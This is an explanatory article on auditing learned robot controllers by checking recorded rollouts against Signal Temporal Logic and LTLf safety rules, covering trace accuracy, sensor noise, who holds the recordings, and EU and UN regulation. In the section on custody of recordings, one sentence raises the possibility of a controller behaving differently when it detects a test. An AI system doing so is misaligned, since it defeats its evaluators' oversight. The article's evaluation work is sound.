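# Judging the Safety of Learned Robot Controllers from Recorded Behaviour

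## What is assessed, and how the procedure works

A learned robot controller, also called a policy, is a function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Engineers train it, usually as a neural network, on demonstrations or by trial and error. Such networks are so large and opaque that it is hard to prove their properties by analysing their internals. An assessor can instead run the robot, record what it does, use a program to check each recording against safety rules written in formal logic, and summarise the results as compliance metrics. Since 2025, several research groups have applied this procedure to small mobile robots and to robot arms that do household tasks.

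The controllers vary widely in size. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) trained one for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. It receives 24 distance readings from a lidar (a laser rangefinder), along with the heading and distance to a goal, and picks one of five turning speeds. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are much larger, take camera images and a verbal instruction and output the motions of an arm. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the controllers they test as functions from an observation and an instruction to a probability distribution over actions, so two runs that start identically can go differently.

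### The loop between controller and world

A controller's action changes the world, and the changed world supplies its next input. Sakano and colleagues write this closed loop as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ))

where xₜ is the state at timestep t (for the wheeled robot, roughly its position and heading and where the obstacles are), π is the controller, and f is the physics that carries one state into the next. From a starting state x₀ the loop generates a sequence x₀, x₁, …, x_T. One such run is a rollout, and its time-stamped record is a trace. A real controller rarely sees the whole state, so Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, let the action depend on everything the system has observed so far.

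Because the controller and its environment form a loop, a validator cannot judge safety by looking at the controller's outputs one at a time. The command "turn left" is harmless in an open room but causes a collision beside a wall. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. This rule concerns both the pedestrians and the vehicle, so a validator has to examine them together.

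A snapshot of the whole scene is often not enough either. A robot 0.4 m from a chair may be passing it or stuck there. Sakano and colleagues mention oscillation and slow drift towards failure, in which each momentary state looks acceptable but the sequence does not. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives kitchen examples. A grasp has to stay stable until the robot releases the object, and a gripper that has touched raw food must be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl. Whether contact with the bowl is safe therefore depends on what happened earlier, perhaps a minute before.

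### Black, white and grey boxes

Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its function is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, a white box if it can be described analytically or in a formal modelling language, and a grey box if some of its structure is known but a full description is not available. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, sorts systems by the model an analyst has of them. A white box has a model that accurately reflects the implementation, a grey box has one that hides or abstracts part of it by design, and a black box has no reliable model, so the analyst can only watch its executions.

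Controllers are treated as black boxes partly because of secrecy, but mainly because networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for white-box verification. Even a company that holds every parameter of its own network may be no better placed to verify it than an outside regulator. Sakano and colleagues, who write with regulators in mind, treat the entire autonomy software (perception, planning and control) as a single black box.

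Assessors can still inspect the environment around the controller. Peng and colleagues read contacts and object positions directly from the simulator's state, which gives them far better information about the scene than the policy gets from its cameras.

### The procedure in five steps

Under one of the rules Sakano and colleagues wrote for the TurtleBot3, a robot that comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle must move away within 50 timesteps. The walk-through below uses invented numbers of rollouts and violations.

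1. Run. The assessors choose starting positions, obstacles and goals, and let the controller drive until the robot arrives, hits something or runs out of time. They do this 20 times. Published audits use more: Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, ran most of their tabletop policies for 200 episodes on each suite of tasks, with fixed random seeds so that every policy met the same initial states.

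2. Record. At every timestep a logger writes down the distance to the nearest obstacle. The log needs every signal that occurs in the rules, a condition that AIT's *Runtime Monitoring*, an entry in a catalogue of verification patterns, spells out for its own example of automated valet parking, where the signals include positions, speeds and turning angles. Logging should also leave the run as it was. Fan and colleagues record forces and displacements without changing the policy's observations, its actions, the initial states or the test for success.

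3. Formalise. Someone turns the English rule into a formula. The one predicate here, a basic statement about a single moment, is "the distance is at least 0.5 m". The formula then reads: always, if the predicate is false, it becomes true within 50 timesteps. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) serves for rules like this one about measured quantities and deadlines, and linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) for the order and persistence of true-or-false events. In practice this step comes before the recording, because the formula determines which signals to log.

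4. Check. A program goes through each trace and returns a verdict. In one trace the distance drops below 0.5 m at step 120 and is back at 0.5 m by step 150, which complies. In another it drops at step 200 and recovers only at step 262. The robot had until step 250 to get clear, so the trace violates the rule, however uneventful the rest of the run. In the terms of *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018), the formula picks out a set of valid executions and the checker decides whether this execution is a member. It needs the trace and the formula, and nothing from inside the controller.

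5. Summarise. If 17 of the 20 traces comply, the satisfaction rate is 85%. If 16 rollouts reached the goal and the robot lingered in 2 of those, there are 2 unsafe successes. With STL the assessors can also report by what margin each trace complied or failed. Fan and colleagues are careful about the name of their own summary figure: their safety rate measures compliance with the applicable rules and does not certify physical safety.

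### Neighbouring methods

Several other methods use the same kind of formula or appear to answer the same question. The table compares the access each method needs and what a clean result from it would establish.

| Method | Access to the controller | What it examines | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | White box, as a finite model | Every execution of the model | No execution of the model violates the rule |
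| Reachability analysis | Usually white box, with a model of the robot's dynamics | A set that encloses all states reachable from a starting region | In the model, the robot cannot enter the unsafe states from that region |
| Runtime monitoring with intervention | Black box suffices | The current run, up to now | No violation so far in this run |
| Falsification | Black box suffices | Runs that a search selects as likely to fail | The search found no violation |
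| Success rate | Black box suffices | Whether each run achieved its goal | The robot completed its task in a given share of runs |
| Post hoc checking | Black box suffices | Complete recorded runs | These runs comply |

Model checking and reachability analysis aim at proof over all behaviours, which a set of recordings can never provide, but both need a model of the system. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that the discrete models needed for model checking are unrealistic for most robot environments and grow combinatorially. Reachability analysis scales better, but the set-propagation variety, which pushes a whole region of states through the network and the dynamics step by step, depends on highly accurate, deterministic models, and its demonstrations are mostly on small simulated systems such as quadrotors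 and simplified cars. Recordings have the advantage of coming from the system itself, or at least from the actual controller in a simulator, whereas a proof holds for the model, and somebody must still argue that the model matches the robot.

Runtime monitoring and post hoc checking use the same formulas, and often the same checking programs, but they differ in when the check happens and whether it acts on the robot. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that detect an error during execution, after which the policy can halt and a person can take over. The monitors of Peng and colleagues also update at each step of the rollout, but the run continues unchanged after a violation. Anyone can reproduce these monitors' verdicts from the trajectory alone, so the audit gives the same information as a check done afterwards.

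Computer scientists call checking afterwards offline monitoring. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) defines an offline monitor as one that is entirely independent of the system and receives the trace once the system has terminated or has logged enough events. An offline monitor has the complete record, whereas a live monitor has only the run so far, so Bollig gives the live monitor a third verdict, "unknown", beside true and false. Offline monitoring cannot prevent a violation, such as the robot lingering, because it detects the violation only after it has happened.

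Falsification is a search for conditions under which the controller violates a rule. A single violation shows that the controller can fail, but Manganaris and colleagues stress that an unsuccessful search proves nothing. The search by itself also doesn't measure how often the controller fails, because it favours bad cases by design. Corso and colleagues treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task, and the simplest way to do this is to use the satisfaction rate over representative rollouts.

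Most robot benchmarks report success rates, which cannot replace a safety check. Peng and colleagues found that 6% to 21% of successful rollouts, depending on the policy, violated the safety specification.

### Where the procedure came from

The procedure draws on two lines of work. The first, runtime verification, checks single executions against a formal property and took its name from a workshop in 2001. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu, at NASA's Ames Research Center, built an early tool that checked Java programs against temporal logic, intended for use with spacecraft and rovers. Runtime verification was a field of its own by the time Leucker and Schallhart (2009) compared it with model checking and testing in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*. STL, which Maler and Nickovic had introduced in 2004, extended the rules from true-or-false events to measured quantities such as distance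 and speed. The second line, black-box safety validation, developed around aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars, where the software was too complex for proof and real-world tests were dangerous. Engineers simulated the system and searched for failures, often using a temporal logic formula to define what counted as one. Learned robot policies are also too complex for proof and dangerous to test in the real world. Sakano and colleagues applied STL to recorded rollouts from the standpoint of a regulator who cannot inspect the policy, and in 2026 Huang, Fan and Peng, each with separate colleagues, applied temporal-logic checking to large policies for robot arms.

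### From compliant traces to a safe controller

Suppose all 20 traces of the wheeled robot had complied. A buyer or regulator would want to conclude that the controller is safe. Corso and colleagues accept a system as safe if an adequate search has found no failure, or if the probability of failure is below an acceptable threshold. The threshold is the natural choice for recorded rollouts, so "safe" here means that a run of the controller in actual use has an acceptably low probability of violating a real safety requirement.

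The traces alone do not deliver it. AIT's catalogue entry notes as a limitation that the analysis of individual traces cannot by itself give confidence in a system's correctness, and Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not address coverage or rare events. Seven premises have to hold as well:

1. The trace records what happened. When the log gives 0.6 m, the robot really was 0.6 m from the nearest obstacle at that timestep.
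2. The formulas express safety. A run that satisfies all of them is one that informed people would call safe, with no serious hazard left out.
3. The verdicts are correct. The program returns "satisfied" exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.
4. The summary metrics keep what matters. No fact about the individual runs that would change the judgement disappears when the assessors reduce them to a few numbers.
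5. The rollouts are numerous enough. A low share of violations among them supports a low probability of violation, within an uncertainty that the assessors can state.
6. The rollouts are drawn as use would draw them. Rooms, obstacles, goals, instructions and disturbances turn up in the test about as often as they will in use.
7. The controller behaves in use as it does under test. Faced with the same situation, it acts in the same way in both. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, identifies as the assumption behind all black-box evaluation that behaviour under test reliably predicts performance in deployment.

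Showing that the controller can behave unsafely requires much less evidence than showing that it is safe. One violating trace is enough, provided that the record is accurate, violating the formula really is a hazard, and the verdict is correct.

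## The recorded rollout and the independence of the check

A checking program works only on the trace, so an error in the trace becomes an error in the verdict. The trace may misrepresent what happened because the simulator or sensors supplied wrong values, or because the people who run the robot and keep the recordings passed on a misleading set, by accident or on purpose.

### What goes into a trace

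Fan and colleagues describe the smallest record their checker can work with. A header gives the task, the object the robot has to move, the role of every other body in the scene (robot, furniture or bystander) and the length of a timestep. Each timestep has an entry with the gripper's position, the objects' positions and orientations, every contact with its force in newtons, the torque in each joint, and a flag for whether the gripper is touching something. A program uses these raw values to calculate the few numbers used in the formulas. Bystander displacement, for example, is the largest distance that any object other than the target has moved from its starting place.

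The traces have 20 entries per second. A gripper moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm between entries, so it can cross a narrow forbidden zone without any entry recording it there. The assessor also needs the correct time between entries to convert deadlines from seconds into numbers of entries. If the assessor assumes 20 entries per second but the logger wrote only 10, a one-second deadline becomes a two-second one. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), a tool that connects STL formulas to nine simulation environments, computes the interval from the simulator's control frequency and takes one sample after every executed action, even when the policy outputs actions in batches.

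Labels are another source of error. In the data files of Fan and colleagues, the signal for the tilt of a held object has a name that begins with "wrist tilt". They document this mismatch, but an auditor who relied on the name alone would misread the results once the object had slipped in the grip. SPECOLA has a command that checks, before the run starts, whether every name in a formula exists in the connected scene, but it doesn't catch a name that exists and means something else.

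Later checks can use only the signals that were logged. Fan and colleagues added a new rule, on twisting loads, to recordings they already had. The simulator had logged the necessary signal, so they could score 600 rollouts against the new rule and all the existing ones in 1.3 seconds on one processor core. A rule about the distance to a person or about spilled liquid would have needed new instruments and probably new rollouts. If a signal is missing, their checker drops the rules that depend on it rather than counting them as satisfied. Readers of the results therefore need the list of rules that applied, because a robot with few sensors is checked against fewer rules and so may show fewer violations.

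### Exact values from an approximate world

A simulator's log contains no measurement noise, since the logger copies positions and forces directly from the physics engine's state. The values are exact for the simulated scene, but that scene may differ from a real one. Contact forces are the main concern. Fan and colleagues warn that MuJoCo, the physics engine used in both of their benchmarks, resolves contact once per step. This smooths short, hard impacts, so the size of a recorded peak is partly an artefact of the engine.

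The warning affects a large part of their results. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 40% of rollouts exceeded the 200 N limit on contact force, which was violated more often than any other rule. In the median violating rollout, the longest excursion above the limit lasted only four timesteps, and in LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, it lasted only one.

To see how much depended on such peaks, Fan and colleagues scored the same recordings again and counted a force violation only if the force stayed above 200 N for two timesteps in a row, or a tenth of a second. That removed 64% of the force violations in LIBERO and 30% in RoboCasa-365. The share of successful kitchen rollouts with at least one violation of any kind fell from 38–56%, depending on the policy, to 26–46%. The lower figures aren't necessarily the truer ones, because a real blow can be over in less than a tenth of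 a second. But even if every one-step peak were an artefact, each policy would still have broken a rule in at least a quarter of its successes. (The same engine also produced the magnitudes of the longer excursions, so this is not a firm lower limit.)

Huang and colleagues face a similar problem, because simulator noise can make their true-or-false predicates briefly change value. Where necessary, they require a condition to persist for a short time, or allow a short grace period, before it counts. Such a window effectively changes the rule, so the published specification should state its length.

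Sometimes the scene is faulty before the robot has done anything. Fan and colleagues found that 17 of 22,500 rollouts violated a rule in their first entry. Twelve of them shared one tabletop starting state, in which two bodies were already pressed together with more than 200 N. Fan and colleagues kept these rollouts in their tables, where each lowers a policy's safety rate on one suite by at most half a percentage point. That effect is tiny, but an assessor who ran only a few starting states, one of them faulty, could blame the controller for a fault in the scene.

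### Estimates from a real robot

On a real robot, nobody can read the state directly. Fan and colleagues examined what a real robot would need to supply each of the nine signals their rules use. Standard equipment supplies three, five need calibrated instruments and adjusted thresholds, and one needs extra sensors outside the robot. The table gives the main cases.

| Quantity | Source on a real robot | Weak point |
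|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | Torque sensors in the joints, or motor current | The limit has to match the actual motors |
| Force of a held object on furniture | Force sensor at the wrist | The assessor has to subtract the weight and inertia of the object |
| Force of the arm on furniture | Estimate from joint torques and a model of the scene | Gives one combined force, not the peak at each contact |
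| Tilt of a held object | Orientation of the wrist, from the joint angles | Wrong as soon as the object slips |
| Movement of bystander objects | External cameras or motion capture | No sensor in the robot measures it |
| Force between two loose objects | Sensors in the objects themselves | Out of reach of every sensor on the robot |

These estimates contain noise, and its effect on the verdict depends on the form of the rule. As an invented example, suppose a wheeled robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from obstacles, and it actually stays 0.55 m away for 400 timesteps. Suppose also that its lidar's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Each reading has a 0.6% chance of falling below 0.5 m. Over 400 readings, the chance of at least one such reading is 92%, so the checker will very likely report a violation in a run that had none. If two low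 readings in a row were needed for a violation, the chance of a false report would drop to about 1.5%.

One stray reading can create a violation of an "always" rule, but it can also hide a violation of a recovery rule. The TurtleBot3's recovery rule allows the robot 50 timesteps to get back to 0.5 m. Suppose the robot stays at 0.48 m from step 200 until step 262, which violates the rule, but the lidar reads 0.51 m once, at step 240. The checker counts that reading as a recovery and restarts the clock. Neither of the two remaining stretches is longer than 50 steps, so the trace complies.

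If the assessor knows a limit on the sensor's error, they can allow for it when checking rules in which a larger distance can only help, such as these two. Suppose every reading is within 3 cm of the truth. The assessor first subtracts 3 cm from every reading and runs the checker. If the trace still complies, the real run complied too. The assessor then adds 3 cm to every original reading and runs the checker again. If the trace still violates the rule, so did the real run. A trace that fails the first test and passes the second is undecided. The lingering robot above would be undecided, which is much better than a false "complies". The method does not work for a sensor that occasionally gives a wildly wrong value, because its error has no useful limit.

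### A video-labelled pilot on a real arm

Fan and colleagues also ran a small hardware test on an SO-101, a cheap arm with five joints and a gripper. Its controller was SmolVLA, a VLA they had also assessed in simulation. They trained it further on 200 demonstrations that people gave by controlling the same arm remotely. In each of four tasks, the arm had to pick up a different item (a packet of strawberry jello, a packet of butter, a fruit punch or a blue can) and put it in a box on a table with other household objects. They ran each task ten times and recorded the runs with one camera in front of the arm and one on its wrist.

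The arm has no force or torque sensors, so the team could not check any of the force and torque rules. The tilt rule did not apply to sealed packages, and the team had no validated model for detecting when the arm collided with itself. That left two of the eight families of rules, and one researcher judged both by eye from the videos. A run violated the displacement rule if any other object visibly moved or tipped over. It violated the grasp rule if the target visibly slid in the fingers or fell before its intended release over the box.

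The arm completed the task in 26 of 40 runs, and 4 of those 26 were unsafe successes. In all four, the object slipped or dropped too early but still ended up in the box, and in one the arm also moved a bystander object. The other four displacements of bystander objects happened in failed runs.

This shows that unsafe successes happen outside simulators, but gives only a rough idea of how often. With 26 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 6% to 34%. Each video was labelled by one member of the team, so there is no measure of how closely two people would agree. A person watching a video is also more likely to miss small movements than the simulator, which applies a limit of 5 mm. Four families of rules had no signal, so a better-equipped arm performing the same runs could only have added violations to the count.

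The pilot also points to a possible gap in the simulated results. On the real arm, the grasp rule was broken most often, in 6 of the 28 runs in which the arm lifted the object. In LIBERO, no rollout from any of the 18 policies violated the corresponding rule. The two figures are not directly comparable because the robots, tasks and criteria differ. One likely reason for the lack of violations in LIBERO is that the simulated rule registers one only when an object sinks by 2 cm while the gripper reports contact with it. An object that falls clear of the fingers is no longer in contact, so the rule does not register the fall, although a person watching the video would count it as a violation.

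### Three meanings of "external"

People who call a safety check external or independent may mean that it is outside the controller's internals, the training process, or the developer's organisation. An audit can have one of these properties without the others.

No check on recorded behaviour relies on the controller's internals, but a developer's own staff can run such a check as well as anyone else.

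A check is outside the training process if nobody has used its rules, scores or scenarios to improve the controller. Fan and colleagues deliberately gave up this separation in one experiment by using their checker's verdicts to train a policy to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones, then measuring the result with the same rules and checker. They tested the policy from starting states that were not used in training, so the gain was not mere memorisation of particular scenes. But any error in the rules or the recorded signals affects both the training and the test. If a simulator understates the force of a certain kind of knock, training on the checker's verdicts will not discourage that knock, and the test will not catch it.

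Buyers and the public usually take an independent check to mean one done outside the developer's organisation. *SAFE-SMART* (Sanano, An and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of *ROVER*, which spells the first author's name Sakano. It has regulators write the rules, collect the traces and run the checker, while designers keep the model and retrain it. In the paper's experiments, one research team played both parts. The main audit by Fan and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. A university team took policies that others had released, ran them with the accompanying code, and changed only the part that feeds in the camera images. In the SO-101 pilot, by contrast, the same team trained the controller, ran it and judged the videos.

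### Who does which job

The developer or someone else can do any of the five jobs in an audit, and each choice allows a different kind of error.

| Job | Risk if the developer does it | Risk if an outsider does it |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | Leaves out hazards that the controller handles badly | Doesn't know the hazards peculiar to this machine |
| Choose the scenarios | Stays close to the training data | Picks situations that the robot will rarely meet |
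| Run the robot | Repeats the test and reports the best batch | Sets the robot up wrongly, or gets a different version from the one on sale |
| Hold the recordings | Deletes or edits inconvenient runs | Has to store and protect private data, such as video from homes |
| Run the checker | Connects a formula to the wrong signal and nobody notices | Can make the same mistake |

Scoring is the easiest job to give an outsider because it takes only seconds. Running the robot is expensive, so it is tempting to leave that to the developer and have the outsider check the recorded files. This arrangement protects against wrong verdicts, but the developer can still choose which runs to submit. Suppose a controller violates a rule in 10% of its runs. A batch of 20 runs then has a 12% chance of containing no violations. If the developer runs ten such batches and submits the cleanest, the chance that the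 submitted batch contains no violations rises to 73%, even though every trace in it is genuine and every verdict is correct.

The remedy is to set the list of runs beforehand. In a simulator, a random seed determines the starting state, so an outsider can name the seeds in advance and demand a trace for each. For one policy, Fan and colleagues used only 20 of the 200 available runs per task, but chose them by a seeded random draw that others could repeat. On a real robot, no seed reproduces the scene, so the check needs an observer in the room or a log with consecutive run numbers instead.

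Content hashes can reveal later changes to a recording. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Fan and colleagues used hashes to record which starting states they had set aside for testing. A developer could likewise deposit the hash of each recording with an outsider on the day of the run, which would expose any later edit. It would not expose a false reading in the original file or a run whose hash the developer never deposited. No custody arrangement helps against a controller that behaves differently when it detects a test.

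### What the law requires manufacturers to record and report

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets recording requirements for machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and operate with some degree of autonomy. Their control systems must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of the software that performs safety functions, and the data must be kept for one year after collection. For machinery in general, a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must run for five years after each upload. The manufacturer must also protect software and data critical for compliance against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

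These duties would help an auditor with some of the problems above. The version log, and the duty to make the installed safety software identifiable at all times, allow an authority to check that the controller under test is the one on the market. But the required data are not a full trace. If a learned policy moves an arm and a separate force limiter performs the safety function, the data must include the limiter's decisions but not the positions of the cups on the table. Both logs exist exclusively to demonstrate conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority, so the provision gives buyers and independent researchers no right to see them. The *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), published by the safety equipment manufacturer Pilz, gives 20 January 2027 as the date on which the new requirements become mandatory, so on that schedule they do not yet bind manufacturers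 in October 2026.

The vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a regulation on fully driverless systems for road vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that vehicles must carry data recording systems. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185 and notes that the final changes in June also affected the data recording specifications.

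UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems covering the whole life of the driving system, and must continuously monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road. Test environments, including simulators, must meet credibility criteria. This requirement addresses the problem that Fan and colleagues raise about contact forces, since a manufacturer who relies on simulated runs now has to justify the simulator as well.

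A parallel Global Technical Regulation came up for approval at the same session. The proposal summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists virtual, track and real-world testing and a documented safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can drive safely. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on the draft, the regulation would take effect only through each country's own rulemaking, and it relies on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics.

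Under the UN rules as these sources describe them, the manufacturer builds the safety case, ensures that the test environments are credible and reports on its vehicles once they are on the road, while others audit how it manages safety. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the auditors examine the selection of runs. Reporting from the road reduces this dependence somewhat, because the manufacturer does not choose the situations its vehicles meet there. GlobalAutoRegs lists candidate amendments from the European Commission for a second phase. They cover audits of the safety management system and in-service reporting, and would add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures.

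## Writing safety rules as temporal logic formulas

An accurate recording helps only if the assessor checks it against the right rules. Writing a rule as a formula makes it unambiguous, but the rule can still permit something dangerous or forbid something harmless. The second premise, that the formulas express safety, therefore depends on the choices people make when translating English sentences into logic.

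### The syntax of LTLf and STL

Both languages build formulas from predicates. In LTLf, a predicate such as "the gripper holds the cup" is true or false at each timestep. In STL, a predicate compares a number with a threshold c. Manganaris and colleagues give the general form as μ(s) ≥ c, where μ computes the number from the state s. "The speed v is at most 1 m/s" fits this form with μ(s) = −v and c = −1, though people usually write v ≤ 1.

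Formulas combine predicates using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "implies" (→) and temporal operators. The table defines each temporal operator at step t of a finite recording, where φ and ψ stand for any formula.

| Operator | Written | Meaning at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Next | X φ | There is a next step, and φ holds there |
| Always | G φ | φ holds at every step from t to the end |
| Eventually | F φ | φ holds at t or at some later step |
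| Until | φ U ψ | ψ holds at t or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that |
| Weak until | φ W ψ | Either φ U ψ holds, or φ holds from t to the end |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step. Peng and colleagues take only "next" and "until" as basic and define the other operators from them. For example, F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ. STL has no "next", but its other operators can have a time window. F[0,60] φ requires φ to hold at some point within the next 60 steps, and G[0,60] φ requires φ to hold at every one of those steps.

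Tools differ in whether these windows look forward or back from the current step. In SPECOLA, F and G look back, so F[0,60] φ means that φ held at some point in the last 60 steps. Suppose a robot has to retract within two seconds after hitting a cupboard door, which an assessor writes as G (hit → F[0,2s] retract). With backward-looking operators, a robot satisfies this formula if it retracted just before the impact, even if it then kept pushing. Anyone who copies a formula from one tool to another has to check first which way each tool's operators look.

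### Four rules, step by step

A speed limit is the simplest rule to translate. If v is the speed of the gripper, "never exceed 1 m/s" becomes G (v ≤ 1). Without the G, the formula would apply only to the first step, when the robot is usually standing still. Fan and colleagues run this check, using a gripper position averaged over five timesteps, but leave it out of their safety score. Their recordings contain no information about nearby people, the load or the stopping distance, so nobody could tell from them whether breaking the limit was dangerous.

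The next rule is for a car with a learned controller: "return to the track within 60 steps". The assessor starts with a predicate for being on the track, |d| ≤ w, where d is the car's distance from the centre line and w is half the track's width. Call this predicate "on". The duty to return is F[0,60] on. It applies only when the car is off the track, and it applies every time that happens, so the whole rule is

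G (¬on → F[0,60] on)

A trace violates this formula only if the car stays off the track for 61 steps in a row. A car that repeatedly touches the track for one step and then leaves it for 60 would comply while spending 98% of its time on the grass. The assessor can exclude this behaviour by writing G (¬on → F[0,60] G[0,20] on), which requires the car to come back and then stay on the track for 21 consecutive steps. The English sentence could mean either formula.

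"Do not accelerate until the turn has levelled out" needs the until operator. Let θ be the steering angle and a the car's forward acceleration. Suppose a turn begins when the steering angle exceeds 15° and has levelled out once the angle is back to 5° or less. The rule becomes

G (|θ| > 15° → (a ≤ 0 U |θ| ≤ 5°))

At a steering angle of 10°, the car may accelerate on the way into the turn but not on the way out. If the assessor used 5° for both limits, the formula would forbid acceleration whenever the angle is above 5°, and the "until" would add only that the car must straighten up before the recording ends. The condition a ≤ 0 also needs some tolerance, because measured acceleration fluctuates around zero even when a car holds its speed.

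For "keep a stable grasp until release", Huang and colleagues write

G (grasped → (stable U released))

where "stable" combines the state of the grasp with the object's motion relative to the gripper. They compile the formula into an automaton, a small program that processes the trace one step at a time and moves between a few states. It stays in an accepting state while the robot holds nothing, moves to a waiting state when a grasp begins, and returns when the robot releases the object cleanly. If the grasp becomes unstable before that, the automaton enters a rejecting state and stays there.

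If the recording ends while the robot is still holding the object firmly, the formula is false, because "until" requires a release. It would be true with weak until, which doesn't require one. Peng and colleagues use weak until for their ordering rules. With weak until, every violation also happens at a definite moment, whereas with ordinary until, a missing release becomes a violation only when the recording ends.

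Without an "until", Fan and colleagues' grasp rule misses an object that falls clear of the fingers. The version with "until" still applies after the fall, provided that "released" means the robot opened its gripper on purpose. Defining "released" as any loss of contact would bring back the gap.

### Reusable templates and an object ontology

Huang and colleagues use ten templates rather than writing a new formula for every task. The templates fall into eight safety categories and have four basic forms. They are informed by a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration technical manual on workplace hazards and by the hygiene rules in the US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code.

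| Form | Rules |
|---|---|
| Never p | No collision or other unsafe contact |
| If p, then q until r | A grasp stays stable until release. After contact with raw food, the robot touches nothing clean until it has been sanitised. It puts no second item into an occupied enclosure until the enclosure is clear. It does not let go of an object it is putting inside something until the object is fully inside. |
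| If p, then eventually q | A released object settles. After hitting a door or drawer, the robot retracts and the mechanism returns to a safe state. Whatever the robot transfers ends up in the intended container. |
| If p, then q at that moment | The robot starts a skill only if the local conditions are safe, for example if the burner is free. It reaches into a cupboard or drawer only when it is fully open. |

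Some templates give odd results when read strictly. The template for occupied enclosures uses the ordinary "until", which requires the enclosure to be cleared before the recording ends. If a robot puts one plate into a microwave and finishes there, the trace violates the formula even though the robot has done nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues count an occasion only once the robot has fulfilled or violated the rule, which presumably keeps such unfinished cases out of their figures. Rules with "eventually" have no deadline except the end of the recording, so a longer recording makes them more lenient. Huang and colleagues add time limits where they consider them necessary.

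The templates refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" rather than to particular objects. These properties come from an ontology called ManipVerse, which classifies each object by what it is, what hazards it poses, what one can do with it, and what role it plays in the scene. ManipVerse links 220 object categories and 42 fixture classes to 60 properties, with 1,569 links in total, or about six per category or class. Some links come from the simulator's own data. Others follow from fixed rules, such as "uncooked meat is raw". A language model proposed the rest, which the team checked.

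This makes it easy to extend a rule to new objects. A rule against heating things that shouldn't be cooked applies to every relevant pair of appliance and contents, without anyone having to list the pairs. But a missing property has equally wide effects. If the ontology did not mark raw chicken as a source of contamination, the hygiene rule would not apply to raw chicken in any kitchen or for any robot, and the omission would not be visible in the traces.

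Even a correct set of rules may leave hazards out. Fan and colleagues looked for hazards in scenes without people by considering how the robot, the object it handles and the surroundings can affect each other. From these interactions, and from the strain on the robot itself, they derived eight families of rules, mostly about force, displacement and tilt. They state that the families do not detect every hazard. Heat damage and hygiene, for example, are missing. A robot that gently moved raw chicken into a clean bowl could comply with all eight families but violate the contamination rule of Huang and colleagues.

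### How the threshold decides the result

Mensah and Kress-Gazit examined a LIBERO task in which the robot has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, 50 times each. The safety rule limited every contact force on the robot to 140 N, which they took from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. OpenVLA-OFT exceeded the limit in 42 of its 49 successful runs and π0.5 in 47 of its 50, each time while a robot finger was pressing the stove button.

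Most of these violations were brief rises in force, but some were long, hard presses. Mensah and Kress-Gazit therefore wrote a second rule that separates the two:

(f < 280) ∧ F[0,0.5s] (f < 140)

Here f is the contact force in newtons, and the operator F covers past time steps. At every step, the force must be below 280 N and must have been below 140 N at some point in the last half-second. OpenVLA-OFT violated this rule in 15 successful runs and π0.5 in 12. Sustained presses caused 14 of the OpenVLA-OFT violations and 9 of the π0.5 violations, and single-step spikes above 280 N caused the rest.

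| Policy | Successes | Exceeded 140 N | Violated the rule that allows brief excursions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 49 | 42 (86%) | 15 (31%) |
| π0.5 | 50 | 47 (94%) | 12 (24%) |

Changing the rule removed about two thirds of the violations found in the same recordings and reversed the ranking of the two policies, although with so few runs the difference between them under either rule could be due to chance. An auditor who reported only the results under the first rule would describe both policies as almost always unsafe on this task.

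The second rule is arguably the better one. Its upper limit is twice the original, and Fan and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 has the same factor of two between brief impacts and sustained pressure. But Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote the second rule after seeing how the policies behaved. That is reasonable when demonstrating a tool. In an audit, a developer could use the same freedom to look for a rule that their robot passes, so the assessor should fix the rules beforehand. Fan and colleagues fixed their thresholds before they evaluated any policy.

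Fan and colleagues also took their force limit from ISO/TS 15066, but arrived at 200 N. The document sets separate limits for different regions of the body rather than a single number. Those limits apply to contact with people, not with stove buttons, tables or cupboards, and the simulated scenes contain no people. A force that would injure a hand may not damage a worktop, while a much smaller force may break a wine glass. Fan and colleagues therefore call their thresholds simulator-side proxies.

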